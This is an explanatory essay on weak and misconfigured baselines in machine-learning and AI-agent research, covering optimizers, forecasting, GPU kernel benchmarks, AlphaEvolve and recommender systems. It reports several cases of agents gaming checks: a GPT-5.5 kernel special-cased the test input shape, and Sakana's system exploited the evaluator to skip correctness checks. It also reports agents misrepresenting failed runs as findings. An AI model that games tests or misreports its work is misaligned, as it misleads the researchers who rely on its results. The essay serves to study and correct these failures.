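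No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The advantage shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best optimizers, including Soap, were only about 1.1 times as fast. Soap's inventors had originally claimed a speedup of 1.4 times, the closest of the published claims to what Wen and colleagues measured. They were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately.

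This doesn't settle the ranking of the new optimizers. Two teams that both worked hard at fair tuning disagreed about Muon, an optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues found that two variants of AdamW beat Muon, but Wen and colleagues found Muon ahead of one of them. Wen and colleagues attributed the disagreement largely to batch size (the amount of data per training step) and partly to learning rates, which they had searched more widely.

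It also doesn't show that the gains are all illusory. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again found a speedup of about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, and 20–30% for a new variant that keeps the size of the weights fixed. It also reports an advantage at 8 billion parameters, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the settings for both methods by hand.

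The newest comparison gives a direct measure of what an untuned baseline costs. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tested 23 configurations each of AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two small image classifiers. With all 23 available to both sides and equal training data, Muon lowered the loss, averaged over the course of training, by 3.25% and 4.46% on the language models and by 17% and 22% on the image classifiers. They then calculated how far each optimizer would fall short of its own best if a researcher had tried only a few of the 23, chosen at random:

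| Configurations tried | AdamW's shortfall | Muon's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

The shortfalls are averages over the four tasks, so they don't apply exactly to any one of them. Still, the 7.52% shortfall from a single randomly chosen AdamW configuration is larger than Muon's entire advantage on either language model. Five trials remove nearly all of that shortfall. A sensible default would presumably do better than a random choice, but the returns from more trials fall quickly here, as they did in the calculation above.

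### What equal tuning means

Everyone in this literature wants baselines to get equal tuning, and it is surprisingly hard to say what that is.

Giving each method the same number of trials is the easiest rule to apply and check. However, Akhtar and colleagues point out that trying 23 configurations of each method does not equalize how much of the search space is covered or how long the tuning takes. In their experiments, Muon processed data at 34–47% of AdamW's speed, so 23 trials of Muon would take two to three times as long as 23 of AdamW. The difference was greater in the film-review experiment, where the neural network took 39 seconds to train on a graphics processor and logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. Equal time would have allowed about 25 trials of logistic regression for every trial of the network.

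Comparing methods at equal compute solves this problem, but the result then depends on how fast each method's code runs. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the optimizers at equal training time instead of equal data, AdamW won on both language models and Muon still won on the image classifiers. A faster implementation of Muon could change the language model results even if the method stayed the same.

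Giving two methods identical settings can leave one better tuned than the other. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) swapped in Muon but kept the learning rates that earlier researchers had tuned for AdamW. The researchers did this for fairness, but they acknowledge that it favours AdamW and call their results a lower bound on what Muon can do. Wen and colleagues found that even similar optimizers can need quite different values. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at each step, worked best at about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Using an identical search range can cause the same problem, because the range may include the best value for only one of the methods.

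Equal expertise with both methods may matter most, but nobody knows how to measure it. Dodge and colleagues note that a popular model benefits from years of other people's experience, which has narrowed the range of settings worth trying. This can put a new method at a disadvantage. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) tests a modified Muon in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants had spent a long time optimizing the training script around the original Muon. The researchers tuned only the learning rate and the settings specific to their version, and they warn that later versions of the script favour the older method. An agent that tests a new idea against a mature codebase is in the same position, and its baseline may be better tuned than the new method.

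Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, conclude that strong baselines are far too hard to obtain. The main evidence for a training algorithm is usually the paper that introduces it, and the researchers who wrote that paper also control the baselines. Dahl and colleagues regard this as a conflict of interest. Later comparisons by outsiders don't resolve the matter, because supporters of any method can find fault with how someone else tuned it. To set baselines for eight optimizers, Dahl and colleagues ran tens of thousands of tuning trials, far more than could normally be run for a single paper or in a single agent run.

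To address this, they built AlgoPerf, a benchmark that sets the same rules for everyone in advance. Each algorithm has to reach a target error on several tasks as fast as possible on the same hardware. Entrants can choose between two sets of tuning rules. External tuning allows a limited number of tuning runs, which can go in parallel, while self-tuning requires the algorithm to find its own settings. Either way, an algorithm that needs a lot of tuning scores worse.

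These rules treat tuning as part of the method. Dahl and colleagues argue that researchers can't compare whole families of algorithms, only specific instances, such as AdamW with a stated search space and tuning budget against another optimizer with its own. The search space can decide the outcome, and in their tests AdamW and a close relative scored higher than two older optimizers in large part because good search spaces for the older ones were hard to construct. Treating tuning as part of the method seems the most workable definition of equal tuning, because no one has to decide whether two different search spaces are equivalent. But it requires a shared benchmark, which an agent working on a new question often won't have. Without one, the agent invents the method, picks the baseline and tunes both, which is the conflict of interest that Dahl and colleagues describe.

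When an agent can't give the new method and the baseline equal tuning budgets, or is unsure what would count as equal, it can give the baseline more. Dodge and colleagues observe that if a method with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning for the winner won't reverse the result. If the method with the large budget wins, the method or the budget could be the reason. A win for the new method would therefore be hard to attribute to tuning, but a loss would leave open which method is better. For example, a lightly tuned model that failed to beat an LSTM that had 1,500 rounds of optimization might have won with more tuning.

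## Wrongly configured and outdated reference implementations

A baseline can be misconfigured or outdated even if it gets the same data and as many tuning trials as the new method. The agent may have misconfigured the baseline by stopping its training early, feeding it empty rewards or leaving a standard hardware setting switched off. An outdated baseline runs as designed but needs replacing because a newer version, a faster setting or a better method has since superseded it.

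Misconfiguration adds to the shortfall B − b, but an outdated baseline may have no shortfall. Using one then causes the same problem as leaving out a stronger method with score C. The reported gain includes C − B, which is progress others had already made.

### The heating-and-cooling run

The run in which an additive model beat an LSTM by 22.4% shows how far one misconfigured baseline can spoil an otherwise careful experiment. According to Fei and colleagues, the agent even computed its scaling constants from the training period alone, so nothing from the test period could leak into training. The formula for R-squared shows how little the LSTM had learned:

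R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecasts) / (variance of the true values)

An R² of 0.076 means that the LSTM's mean squared error was 92.4% of the variance. Its root mean squared error was therefore about 4% lower than that of always forecasting the average.

The same formula gives a rough R² for the winning additive model. If the 22.4% refers to root mean square error, the model's R² was 1 − 0.776² × 0.924, or about 0.44. If it refers to mean squared error, the R² was about 0.28. Both values are below the 0.6 that the agent called typical, so the model that supposedly made a deep network unnecessary may also have forecast poorly.

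In its self-review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" and asked for a persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value. Fei and colleagues estimate that retraining the LSTM or adding the persistence forecast would have taken one line of code. The agent did neither and left the finding unchanged.

A one-step persistence forecast would have been a much stronger baseline than a flat line. If the load has a steady mean and variance, and ρ is the correlation between consecutive values, the persistence forecast's mean squared error is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance, so its R² is 2ρ − 1. It beats the LSTM whenever ρ is above 0.54, and its R² reaches 0.6 when ρ is 0.8. Energy loads tend to change gradually, so it would probably have beaten the LSTM and might well have beaten the additive model.

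### The detector that barely detects

The agent that reported a 9.8-fold gain from wavelets measured it in mean average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the objects in an image and draws fewer false boxes. The agent counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. The standard network scored 0.0152 and the wavelet network scored 0.1495, both far too low to be usable.

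The agent anticipated this objection and wrote that the absolute values were low but that the relative comparison was "the robust finding." That argument can be right if a dataset is difficult for every method, because all the scores then fall and their order may stay the same.

The comparison is much weaker when the networks have barely learned the task. Both detectors were trained from scratch on synthetic images, and with scores this low, the comparison may mostly measure which one learns faster at the start. Wavelets could give a network useful edges early on but add nothing once a standard detector is properly trained.

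### Two sanity tests

These runs fail two simple tests. The baseline should clearly beat a trivial predictor, and it should come near the score that other people have obtained with the same method on comparable data. One number can cover both. Let t be the trivial predictor's score, p the published or typical score and b the baseline's score. The share of the expected performance that the baseline has reached is

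(b − t) / (p − t)

This is 0 for a baseline that has learned nothing and 1 for one that matches earlier results.

In two more of Fei and colleagues' runs, the share was zero. In one, an agent running minimax-m3 built a network to guide a robot that picks objects out of a bin. The source paper reports success rates of 82–91%. The agent shrank the images from 4056 × 3040 pixels to 64 × 64 and trained for 12 epochs instead of 139, and its network succeeded on none of the 50 test bins. The agent attributed the gap to these cuts but still declared the hypothesis falsified "in its strong form."

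In the other run, an agent running deepseek-v4-pro rebuilt tauFisher, a published method that estimates the time on the body's internal clock from gene activity. On the agent's synthetic data, the rebuilt version predicted about 11.5 hours for every sample. It was right to within two hours 16.7% of the time, exactly the rate expected from a constant guess, because a four-hour window covers a sixth of the day. The agent presented this failure as a discovery about the kind of biological signal that tauFisher needs.

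| Implementation | Its score | Trivial score | Expected score | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM for heating and cooling | R² of 0.076 | 0 | above 0.6 | under 13% |
| Standard object detector | 0.0152 | about 0 | well above 0.5 | under about 3% |
| Grasping network | 0% | 0% | 82–91% | 0% |
| Rebuilt tauFisher | 16.7% | 16.7% | above 16.7% | 0% |

The last two runs made an existing method look bad instead of making a new one look good, but the fault is the same, because results from a broken implementation can't show what the method can do.

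The usefulness of the trivial-predictor test depends on which trivial predictor is chosen. The LSTM only narrowly beats a flat line. For data that change gradually, persistence (repeating the last observed value) is a better choice, and for data with a strong daily cycle, the value from the same hour yesterday may be better.

Comparing a baseline with its published score needs care because scores depend on the dataset, the split and the metric. A baseline can fall short on a new dataset because the data are harder or because the set-up is wrong. The clearest way to tell is to run the baseline on the published dataset first, confirm that it reaches the published score, and then run the same code on the new data. If it falls short on the published dataset, the set-up is probably the problem.

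Passing these tests doesn't prove that a baseline is strong either, because they catch broken baselines much more reliably than mediocre ones. In the film-rating experiments of Rendle and colleagues, an agent that only reproduced the old method's published prediction error would have passed, although a careful set-up lowered that error considerably.

### Defaults from training data

Agents can also go wrong before the baseline runs, when they choose a library or version. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the experiments and judged the results, while the coding agent Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a venue for work with AI systems as first authors.

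Because of a bias toward defaults from their training data, the models kept choosing popular libraries, commands and data formats even when their instructions specified something else. In an experiment on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the coding agent kept installing DeepMind's original Hanabi library, which is no longer maintained. The researchers told it to use an alternative, but when an unrelated error came up later, the agent attributed it to the new import and switched back to the old one.

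A more damaging case involved Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning method that learns a model of its environment and trains a controller inside that model. The idea being tested was to change what Dreamer's model learns to reconstruct, so the baseline had to be an ordinary Dreamer. The prompt mentioned modern machine-learning practices, and the agent responded by rewriting all of the original TensorFlow code in PyTorch, the library most researchers now use.

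The rewrite introduced several faults:

- The agent passed dummy rewards of zero instead of the real ones, so the part of Dreamer that estimates future reward had nothing to learn from.
- The image decoder produced pictures of the wrong size, and fixing this took several attempts.
- The plan trained Dreamer on fixed recordings of random actions, although Dreamer has to collect new experience as it learns.

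The baseline scored 95% below established benchmarks. The agents went ahead with the comparison anyway, and the experiment's report stated that the new method matched the baseline. The new method was also broken, because a line of code stopped its main training signal from reaching the model. A separate evaluation agent later compared the baseline with the benchmarks and rejected the experiment. The published-score test therefore worked, but only after the agents had used the compute. They would have used far less if they had run the test before writing the new method.

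Both agents chose what was familiar, the Hanabi agent by keeping an old library and the Dreamer agent by abandoning one, so a rule such as "always use the newest version" wouldn't fix both. It would have been safer for the Dreamer agent to run the original code, however old, and check its score before translating any of it.

Trehan and Chopra got better results by keeping library names out of early planning and supplying specific documentation when coding began. Even then, an error could make the agent revert to its earlier behavior. Their evidence is qualitative and comes from four ideas, with one implementation run each, using models from 2025. It shows that the bias occurs but not how often, and current models may behave differently.

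A run in Fei and colleagues' newer collection suggests that set-up problems still lead agents to abandon strong methods, though this problem had a different cause. An agent running glm-5.2 tried SwinIR, a strong pretrained network for restoring images, but the program hung because processes the agent had killed had jammed the graphics processor. The agent logged this cause but still concluded that SwinIR and a similar network were broken or impractically slow on the hardware. It switched to weaker networks that it trained itself and finished below the published state of the art. If it had been comparing a new restoration method with existing ones, the comparison would have left out the strongest competitors.

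### What a GPU kernel is faster than

The choice of reference matters especially for GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Language models and agents now write kernels, and researchers judge these kernels by their speed-up, the running time of a reference divided by that of the new kernel. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) contains 250 kernel-writing tasks. Each supplies ordinary PyTorch code as the reference, and the model must write faster code that gives the same output. The tasks come in three levels: single operations, short sequences of operations and complete networks.

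A slow reference is harder to spot than a broken forecaster because it gives correct answers. There is no R² of 0.076 to arouse suspicion. The effect on the result is simple multiplication:

speed-up over slow reference = speed-up over fast reference × (slow reference's time / fast reference's time)

#### Precision

Numerical precision accounts for much of that last factor. NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs have supported a mode called TF32 since the Ampere generation. It rounds the inputs of a matrix multiplication to fewer digits and sends the work to Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. One line of PyTorch code switches it on, but KernelBench's standard reference left it off. A generated kernel could therefore show an impressive speedup just by using Tensor Cores, as most practitioners already do.

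In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had seven models each write five kernels per task and kept the fastest correct one. They then changed the evaluation by switching on TF32 in the PyTorch reference and adding hidden correctness tests. With both changes, the average speed-up of GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were now slower than PyTorch.

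On sequences of operations, nearly all of the drop came from the change to the reference. Enabling TF32 in the PyTorch reference, which takes one line of code, lowered GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85. The TF32 change therefore made the reference about 1.9 times as fast on these tasks (1.67/0.88).

A reasonable objection to this correction is that TF32 is less precise, so a full-precision kernel computes more accurate results than the reference it is compared with. The comparison is fair if the user would accept TF32's accuracy and the kernel's author was also free to use TF32. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy negligible for running neural networks. A user who needs full precision should keep TF32 off for both the kernel and the reference.

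GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch on sequences of operations in BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, so the 0.88 does not describe the model's performance in general either. In all of these results, the models wrote kernels without seeing how they performed. Agents that can test and revise their code would probably do better, but their kernels need to be compared with an equally well-configured reference.

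#### Compilation

By default, PyTorch runs a program in eager mode, carrying out each operation as soon as the program reaches it. With torch.compile, it first analyses the program and merges operations where it can, which reduces reads and writes to memory. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) notes that most earlier work compared generated kernels only with eager mode. Trivial edits can sometimes make code slightly faster than eager mode, but rarely faster than compiled code.

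Zhang and colleagues kept eager mode in their corrected benchmark because compilation fails on some programs, because they wanted to repair the existing benchmark rather than replace it, and because whether models can beat a compiler is a different question from whether they can beat uncompiled PyTorch. They expect that a compiled reference would put the models further behind on sequences and complete networks, in which case even 0.88 overstates how well the models do.

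It would be a mistake to conclude that compiled code is always the stronger reference. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often a model's kernel was both correct and faster than each version of PyTorch:

| Model and type of task | Beat eager mode | Beat torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, single operations | 12% | 38% |
| DeepSeek R1, sequences of operations | 36% | 37% |
| OpenAI o1, complete networks | 12% | 4% |

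Compiled code carries some overhead on every run, which can outweigh the savings on small tasks. On single operations, DeepSeek R1 therefore beat the compiled version three times as often as it beat the eager version. A researcher who chose torch.compile for every task because it sounds stricter would have inflated R1's result.

The sensible solution is to time both and use the faster one for each task. The company Turing does this in its KernelQuest benchmark, which also gives each task a target speed that a human engineer has shown to be reachable.

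*The FM Agent* (2025) reports that its agent system achieved speed-ups of 2.08 to 20.77 times over torch.compile on a selection of KernelBench's complete networks. This is a stricter comparison than one with eager mode alone, but a compiled reference can still be slow if TF32, a separate setting, is off. Results on selected tasks also don't give an average for the whole benchmark.

#### Wasteful tasks and old versions

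A reference can also be slow because it does work that doesn't affect the answer. For example, a task might be to compute the average of a softmax. Softmax turns n numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so their average is always 1/n, whatever the input values. A kernel can therefore return the correct answer without reading the input, and its large speed-up comes from skipping the reference's unnecessary work.

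KernelBench originally contained tasks like this. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that quality filters used by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, removed 43 tasks for this and other defects when METR used the benchmark for *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). The lab later repaired most of the faulty tasks. One had applied softmax after averaging everything to a single number, which always gives 1, and another had normalised its data twice to no effect.

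The lab deliberately kept some redundant operations that appear in real programs, which is defensible because removing waste from real code is useful. The result supports the claim that a model can find and remove waste, which is different from the claim that it writes better kernels than NVIDIA's engineers.

The lab also found that dozens of tasks finished within microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could make up most of the measured time and hide real differences in speed. It enlarged the tasks to last between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

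Even a well-chosen reference can become outdated as software changes. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its agents' kernels with ones published earlier by Sakana AI. Sakana used PyTorch 2.5.1, while the newer experiments used a preview of PyTorch 2.10 and a newer version of NVIDIA's software. Both changes can alter which built-in kernels PyTorch selects and how fast they run. The paper uses Sakana's speed-ups as reported, so the two sets of results are measured against different baselines. A kernel that was twice as fast as one version of PyTorch may have a smaller advantage over the next version, or none.

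### Exploits of the scorer

A kernel's speed-up can also be false because the kernel skips work that the task requires. This is a fault in the scoring and makes the kernel's run time too short, whereas a slow reference is a fault in the baseline and makes the reference's run time too long.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the same shape as the benchmark's test input. The standard test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the output was correct, and the kernel scored a speed-up of 374. Unlike the kernel that returns 1/n for the average of a softmax, this one gives the wrong output when an input of that shape contains a negative number, but improving the PyTorch reference would not have exposed the error.

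Zhang and colleagues separated the two problems by changing the reference and the tests independently. The TF32 correction alone affected 21.2% of the tasks, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%. Cheating had the largest effect on single operations, where the hidden tests cut GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17. Switching on TF32 then lowered it to 0.90.

The best-known dispute in this field was mainly about the evaluation code. In February 2025 Sakana AI presented an agent system called the AI CUDA Engineer. The company said it had sped up 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times and gains of 50 times or more on a few operations. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports in an update that the company then admitted the system had found a memory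 exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), documents kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times and introduces a stricter benchmark. Turing reports second-hand that the measured speed-up in that work fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times after the researchers removed contaminated tasks.

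Some of the original large gains could still have had a different explanation, namely an inefficient reference implementation. One of the operations that Sakana singled out was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. Multiplying an N × N matrix by it only rescales the rows, which takes N² multiplications. A reference that treats it as an ordinary matrix performs N³. With N = 4,096, that is 4,096 times as many as necessary, so a 50-fold speed-up could be genuine and still be little evidence that the kernel is good. Determining which explanation applies requires inspecting the code.

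The Stanford lab suggests checking kernel times against the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. NVIDIA's H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second in BF16, so this takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, and any kernel that appears faster must be skipping work or timed incorrectly. The lab proposes this as a test of generated kernels, but it is also useful for references, since one that takes ten times the minimum leaves a lot of room for easy improvement.

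### Forty-eight multiplications

The right reference can depend on a condition that the headline leaves out. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs by repeated mutation and selection, had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. DeepMind compared this with Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm, which multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49.

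Critics soon pointed out that older algorithms need 48 or fewer. Shmuel Winograd's method from 1968 rests on this identity:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

Each entry of the answer is a sum of four products, which the identity turns into two new products and some corrections. The new products for all 16 entries take 32 multiplications. The corrections of the form a₁a₂ depend only on a row of the first matrix, so the four rows need 8 more. The four columns of the second matrix need another 8, which brings the total to 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the number to 46.

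Both methods work only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Expanding Winograd's product gives b₂a₂ where the answer requires a₂b₂. The two are equal for real or complex numbers, so AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications were not a record for a single product of two 4 × 4 matrices of such numbers.

Researchers usually study such small cases in order to multiply large matrices, which they cut into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, repeating the procedure to multiply the blocks. The entries are then matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters, so Winograd's and Waksman's methods fail, while Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's still work. Going from 49 to 48 multiplications saves about 2% at each level of repetition, or roughly 10% for matrices of size 1,024, which take five levels. DeepMind's own AlphaTensor had reached 47 in 2022, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

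Strassen's 49 was therefore the correct baseline for algorithms that can be applied recursively to blocks of complex matrices. DeepMind limited its claim to an improvement "in this setting", and its technical results count only algorithms that never multiply two entries of the same matrix or combine entries from both matrices in one factor, which excludes Winograd's. But a reader who saw only "48 multiplications for complex matrices" could not tell that the claimed improvement depended on this restriction. An agent searching for prior results could miss Waksman's 46 or cite it where it doesn't apply.

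### The same faults in human research

Information retrieval, the study of search engines, is the classic case of a field that kept measuring new methods against outdated baselines. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected a decade of published results on standard test collections from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, often statistically significant, but together they showed little evidence that search had improved over the decade.

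Many of the baselines scored below the median of the systems in the original TREC evaluations, and only a handful of the new methods beat the best automatic system from those evaluations. A paper could therefore improve on its own baseline by a respectable margin and still fall below a score from years before. The old scores were public, so researchers could have compared their results with them at any time. Armstrong and colleagues proposed a shared database of results to make that comparison routine.

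A similar problem appeared recently in reinforcement learning for language models, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for good answers. The baseline is the same model before this training. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examined seven prominent papers, several of which claimed surprising gains from very little data or from rewards that carried almost no information. It found that the papers often reported a much lower score for the untrained model than its developers or independent evaluations had. In some cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly.

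The fault lay in how the researchers had evaluated the untrained models, including the prompt, the sampling settings and the answer format that the grading program required. Suppose that a model solves 65% of a set of problems but writes only three-quarters of its correct answers in the required format. Its measured score is about 49%. Training that teaches it only the format, and no mathematics, can then raise the score by about 16 points, to 65%.

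Learning the format is still a real change in behaviour and may be useful. But a better prompt might produce the same change without training, so researchers need to test the untrained model with that prompt before crediting reinforcement learning with better reasoning.

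## Leaving out the simple baseline

An agent can treat every baseline in its table fairly and still reach a false conclusion if it leaves out a simple, well-known method that would have done just as well. The new method's gains over the other baselines are real, but they don't justify its complexity.

A reader who doesn't know the field can't tell from a results table that a simple baseline is missing, whereas a broken baseline may have a suspiciously low score.

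### What counts as obvious

No experiment can include every existing method, so it would be unreasonable to fault an agent for every omission. Leaving out a baseline is a fault if the method meets two conditions:

1. A specialist who knew the task and the data, but not the results, would name it unprompted.
2. Running it would cost little compared with the rest of the experiment.

The persistence forecast that the agent left out of the heating-and-cooling run met both conditions, since a specialist would have mentioned it and it takes almost no compute to run. A specialist might also mention a huge pretrained forecasting model, but that could take far more compute. Leaving it out would weaken a claim to be state of the art, but it isn't the fault described here. A forgotten formula from an old paper could take almost no compute, but an agent can hardly be blamed for missing something that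 no specialist would have mentioned.

The specialist must not know the results, because a baseline looks obvious once it has won. Older papers can also help correct for hindsight. If comparable papers used the method as a baseline before the experiment, it was an obvious choice at the time.

### Four fields that had to go back

Human researchers have left out simple baselines in several fields, and others later ran them. Ellington and colleagues cite four examples.

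The best-known examples of this problem come from recommender systems. In 2019 Dacrema and colleagues took 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences and reproduced seven with reasonable effort. Simpler heuristics could often outperform six of the seven. One such heuristic, the nearest-neighbour method, recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, without a neural network. The seventh recommender beat the heuristics but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. In 2021 the same group extended the work to 12 reproducible systems, and simple methods could outperform 11 of them. Rendle and colleagues found a different fault in the same field when they reran the film-rating experiments, where the papers had included the old method but set it up badly.

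The second example is long-term forecasting, where researchers had built a series of Transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict many time steps ahead. Ellington and colleagues report that one-layer linear models outperformed the Transformers tested on nine datasets. Such a model predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past values:

forecast for step h = b(h) + Σ w(h, i) × (value i steps ago)

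A single-layer linear model that predicts 96 steps from 336 past values needs 336 × 96 = 32,256 weights and 96 constants, few enough to train quickly on an ordinary computer. In 2023 Nie and colleagues presented PatchTST, a Transformer that reads a series in short segments instead of single time steps, and it did better overall than the linear models on the usual benchmarks. The linear models' earlier lead therefore showed only that the complexity of the earlier Transformers wasn't justified, not that Transformers can't forecast.

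In a 2022 benchmark of 45 tabular datasets, Grinsztajn and colleagues found that tree ensembles outperformed neural networks on medium-sized datasets even after an extensive hyperparameter search, so poor tuning of the networks is unlikely to explain the gap. In 2025, however, Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, outperformed earlier methods, including tree ensembles, on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. A specialist asked today for a baseline on a small table would probably suggest both tree ensembles and TabPFN. An agent that learned from older papers might run only the tree ensembles, which are still a necessary comparison but may no longer be the strongest baseline that takes little compute.

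The last example comes from biology. Researchers want to predict how switching a gene on or off changes the activity of a cell's other genes, and several groups have trained foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) for this. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared five of these models and two other deep networks with simple baselines, and Ellington and colleagues report that none of the seven outperformed them. When the task is to predict the effect of changing two genes together, one of those baselines just adds up the effects of changing each gene alone:

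predicted change(A and B) = change(A) + change(B)

This baseline has no parameters to fit. It also assumes that the genes don't interact, and interactions are much of the reason for wanting a complex model.

Miller and colleagues replied in a 2025 preprint that common metrics for this task are poorly calibrated, and that deep models outperform uninformative baselines on better-calibrated metrics. Both findings could hold, because an uninformative baseline, such as predicting the average response, is easier to beat than one that adds the measured effects of the two genes. The disagreement is partly about which simple baseline a deep model should have to beat.

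The problem hasn't gone away. Ellington and colleagues had a language model write baselines for 36 recent scientific tasks, and these matched or beat the published deep-learning score on 12 of them.

### What reviewers of agents' papers ask for

Agents4Science 2025, the venue for AI-led papers, is a good place to look for missing simple baselines. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports 253 complete submissions, each reviewed by three language models. A human expert also assessed each of the 79 top-scoring papers, and the committee accepted 48.

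Trehan and Chopra's system produced one of the accepted papers. It tested whether jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, can be detected with semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. The paper concluded that semantic entropy often fails to detect them. Two of the four reviewers said that comparisons were missing. A language-model reviewer praised the "appropriate baselines" but wanted a comparison with detectors that examine the content of a text. The human reviewer objected that the paper used mostly simple baselines and tested no stronger defences.

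This paper makes the opposite omission by leaving out stronger competitors, but this weakens it less than it would most papers. If a detector does badly against simple baselines, adding stronger competitors could only make it look worse. The omission would matter if the paper claimed that jailbreaks are hard to detect by any method.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports harsher reviews. Agents worked on the research questions of two human papers, and an author of each human paper reviewed the result. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers criticised poorly motivated experiments, choices that seemed to have been made after seeing the results, and dense writing. Neither quoted review mentions a missing baseline.

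One closely related complaint, though, concerned an agent that tested a few signals from inside a TabPFN-style network, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Leaving signals untested undermines the agent's negative claim, just as leaving out a baseline undermines a positive one.

The design of some systems makes this omission likely. The agent in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* has up to 50 iterations to beat the published method it started from, and then runs ablations. Neither step requires a comparison with a simpler method, so one that beats both the original and the improved version could easily go unnoticed.

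A good review score wouldn't rule out a missing simple baseline. An automated reviewer rated the system's three selected papers at 5.75 out of 10 on average, above the papers from five other systems. But the researchers read some of the papers that had scored higher than a selected one and found more invented numbers and claims in them. A reviewer that misses invented numbers could also miss that a results table has no row for the simple baseline.

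These reviews therefore include examples of missing comparisons, but no clear case of a missing simple baseline. The evidence that agents omit simple baselines in their own experiments comes from the artifacts of their runs, such as the heating-and-cooling run.

### Random sampling as a rival to agents' search

Claims about agents can also lack a simple baseline. In code evolution, the approach behind AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs that an evaluator has scored. When such a system finds a good program, its developers may credit the search procedure. The obvious baseline, which takes very little code, is to ask the same model for many programs independently and keep the best.

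Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran this rival along with a slightly richer one. The richer version, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs and then shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully before it writes the next batch. It doesn't favour programs with high scores. On three kinds of task, all methods had the same budget:

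| Task | Budget per problem | Complex system | Random sampling did at least as well | Sequential sampling did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 of model calls | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Gideoni did part of this work as an intern at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and one of ShinkaEvolve's authors helped with its runs, so careless handling of the complex system is a less likely explanation for the results. But the counts are small, and ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each mathematical problem. Purely independent sampling also did poorly in the machine-learning competitions. The results are good evidence that elaborate rules for selecting programs often add little, but much weaker evidence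 that a model gains nothing from seeing its earlier work.

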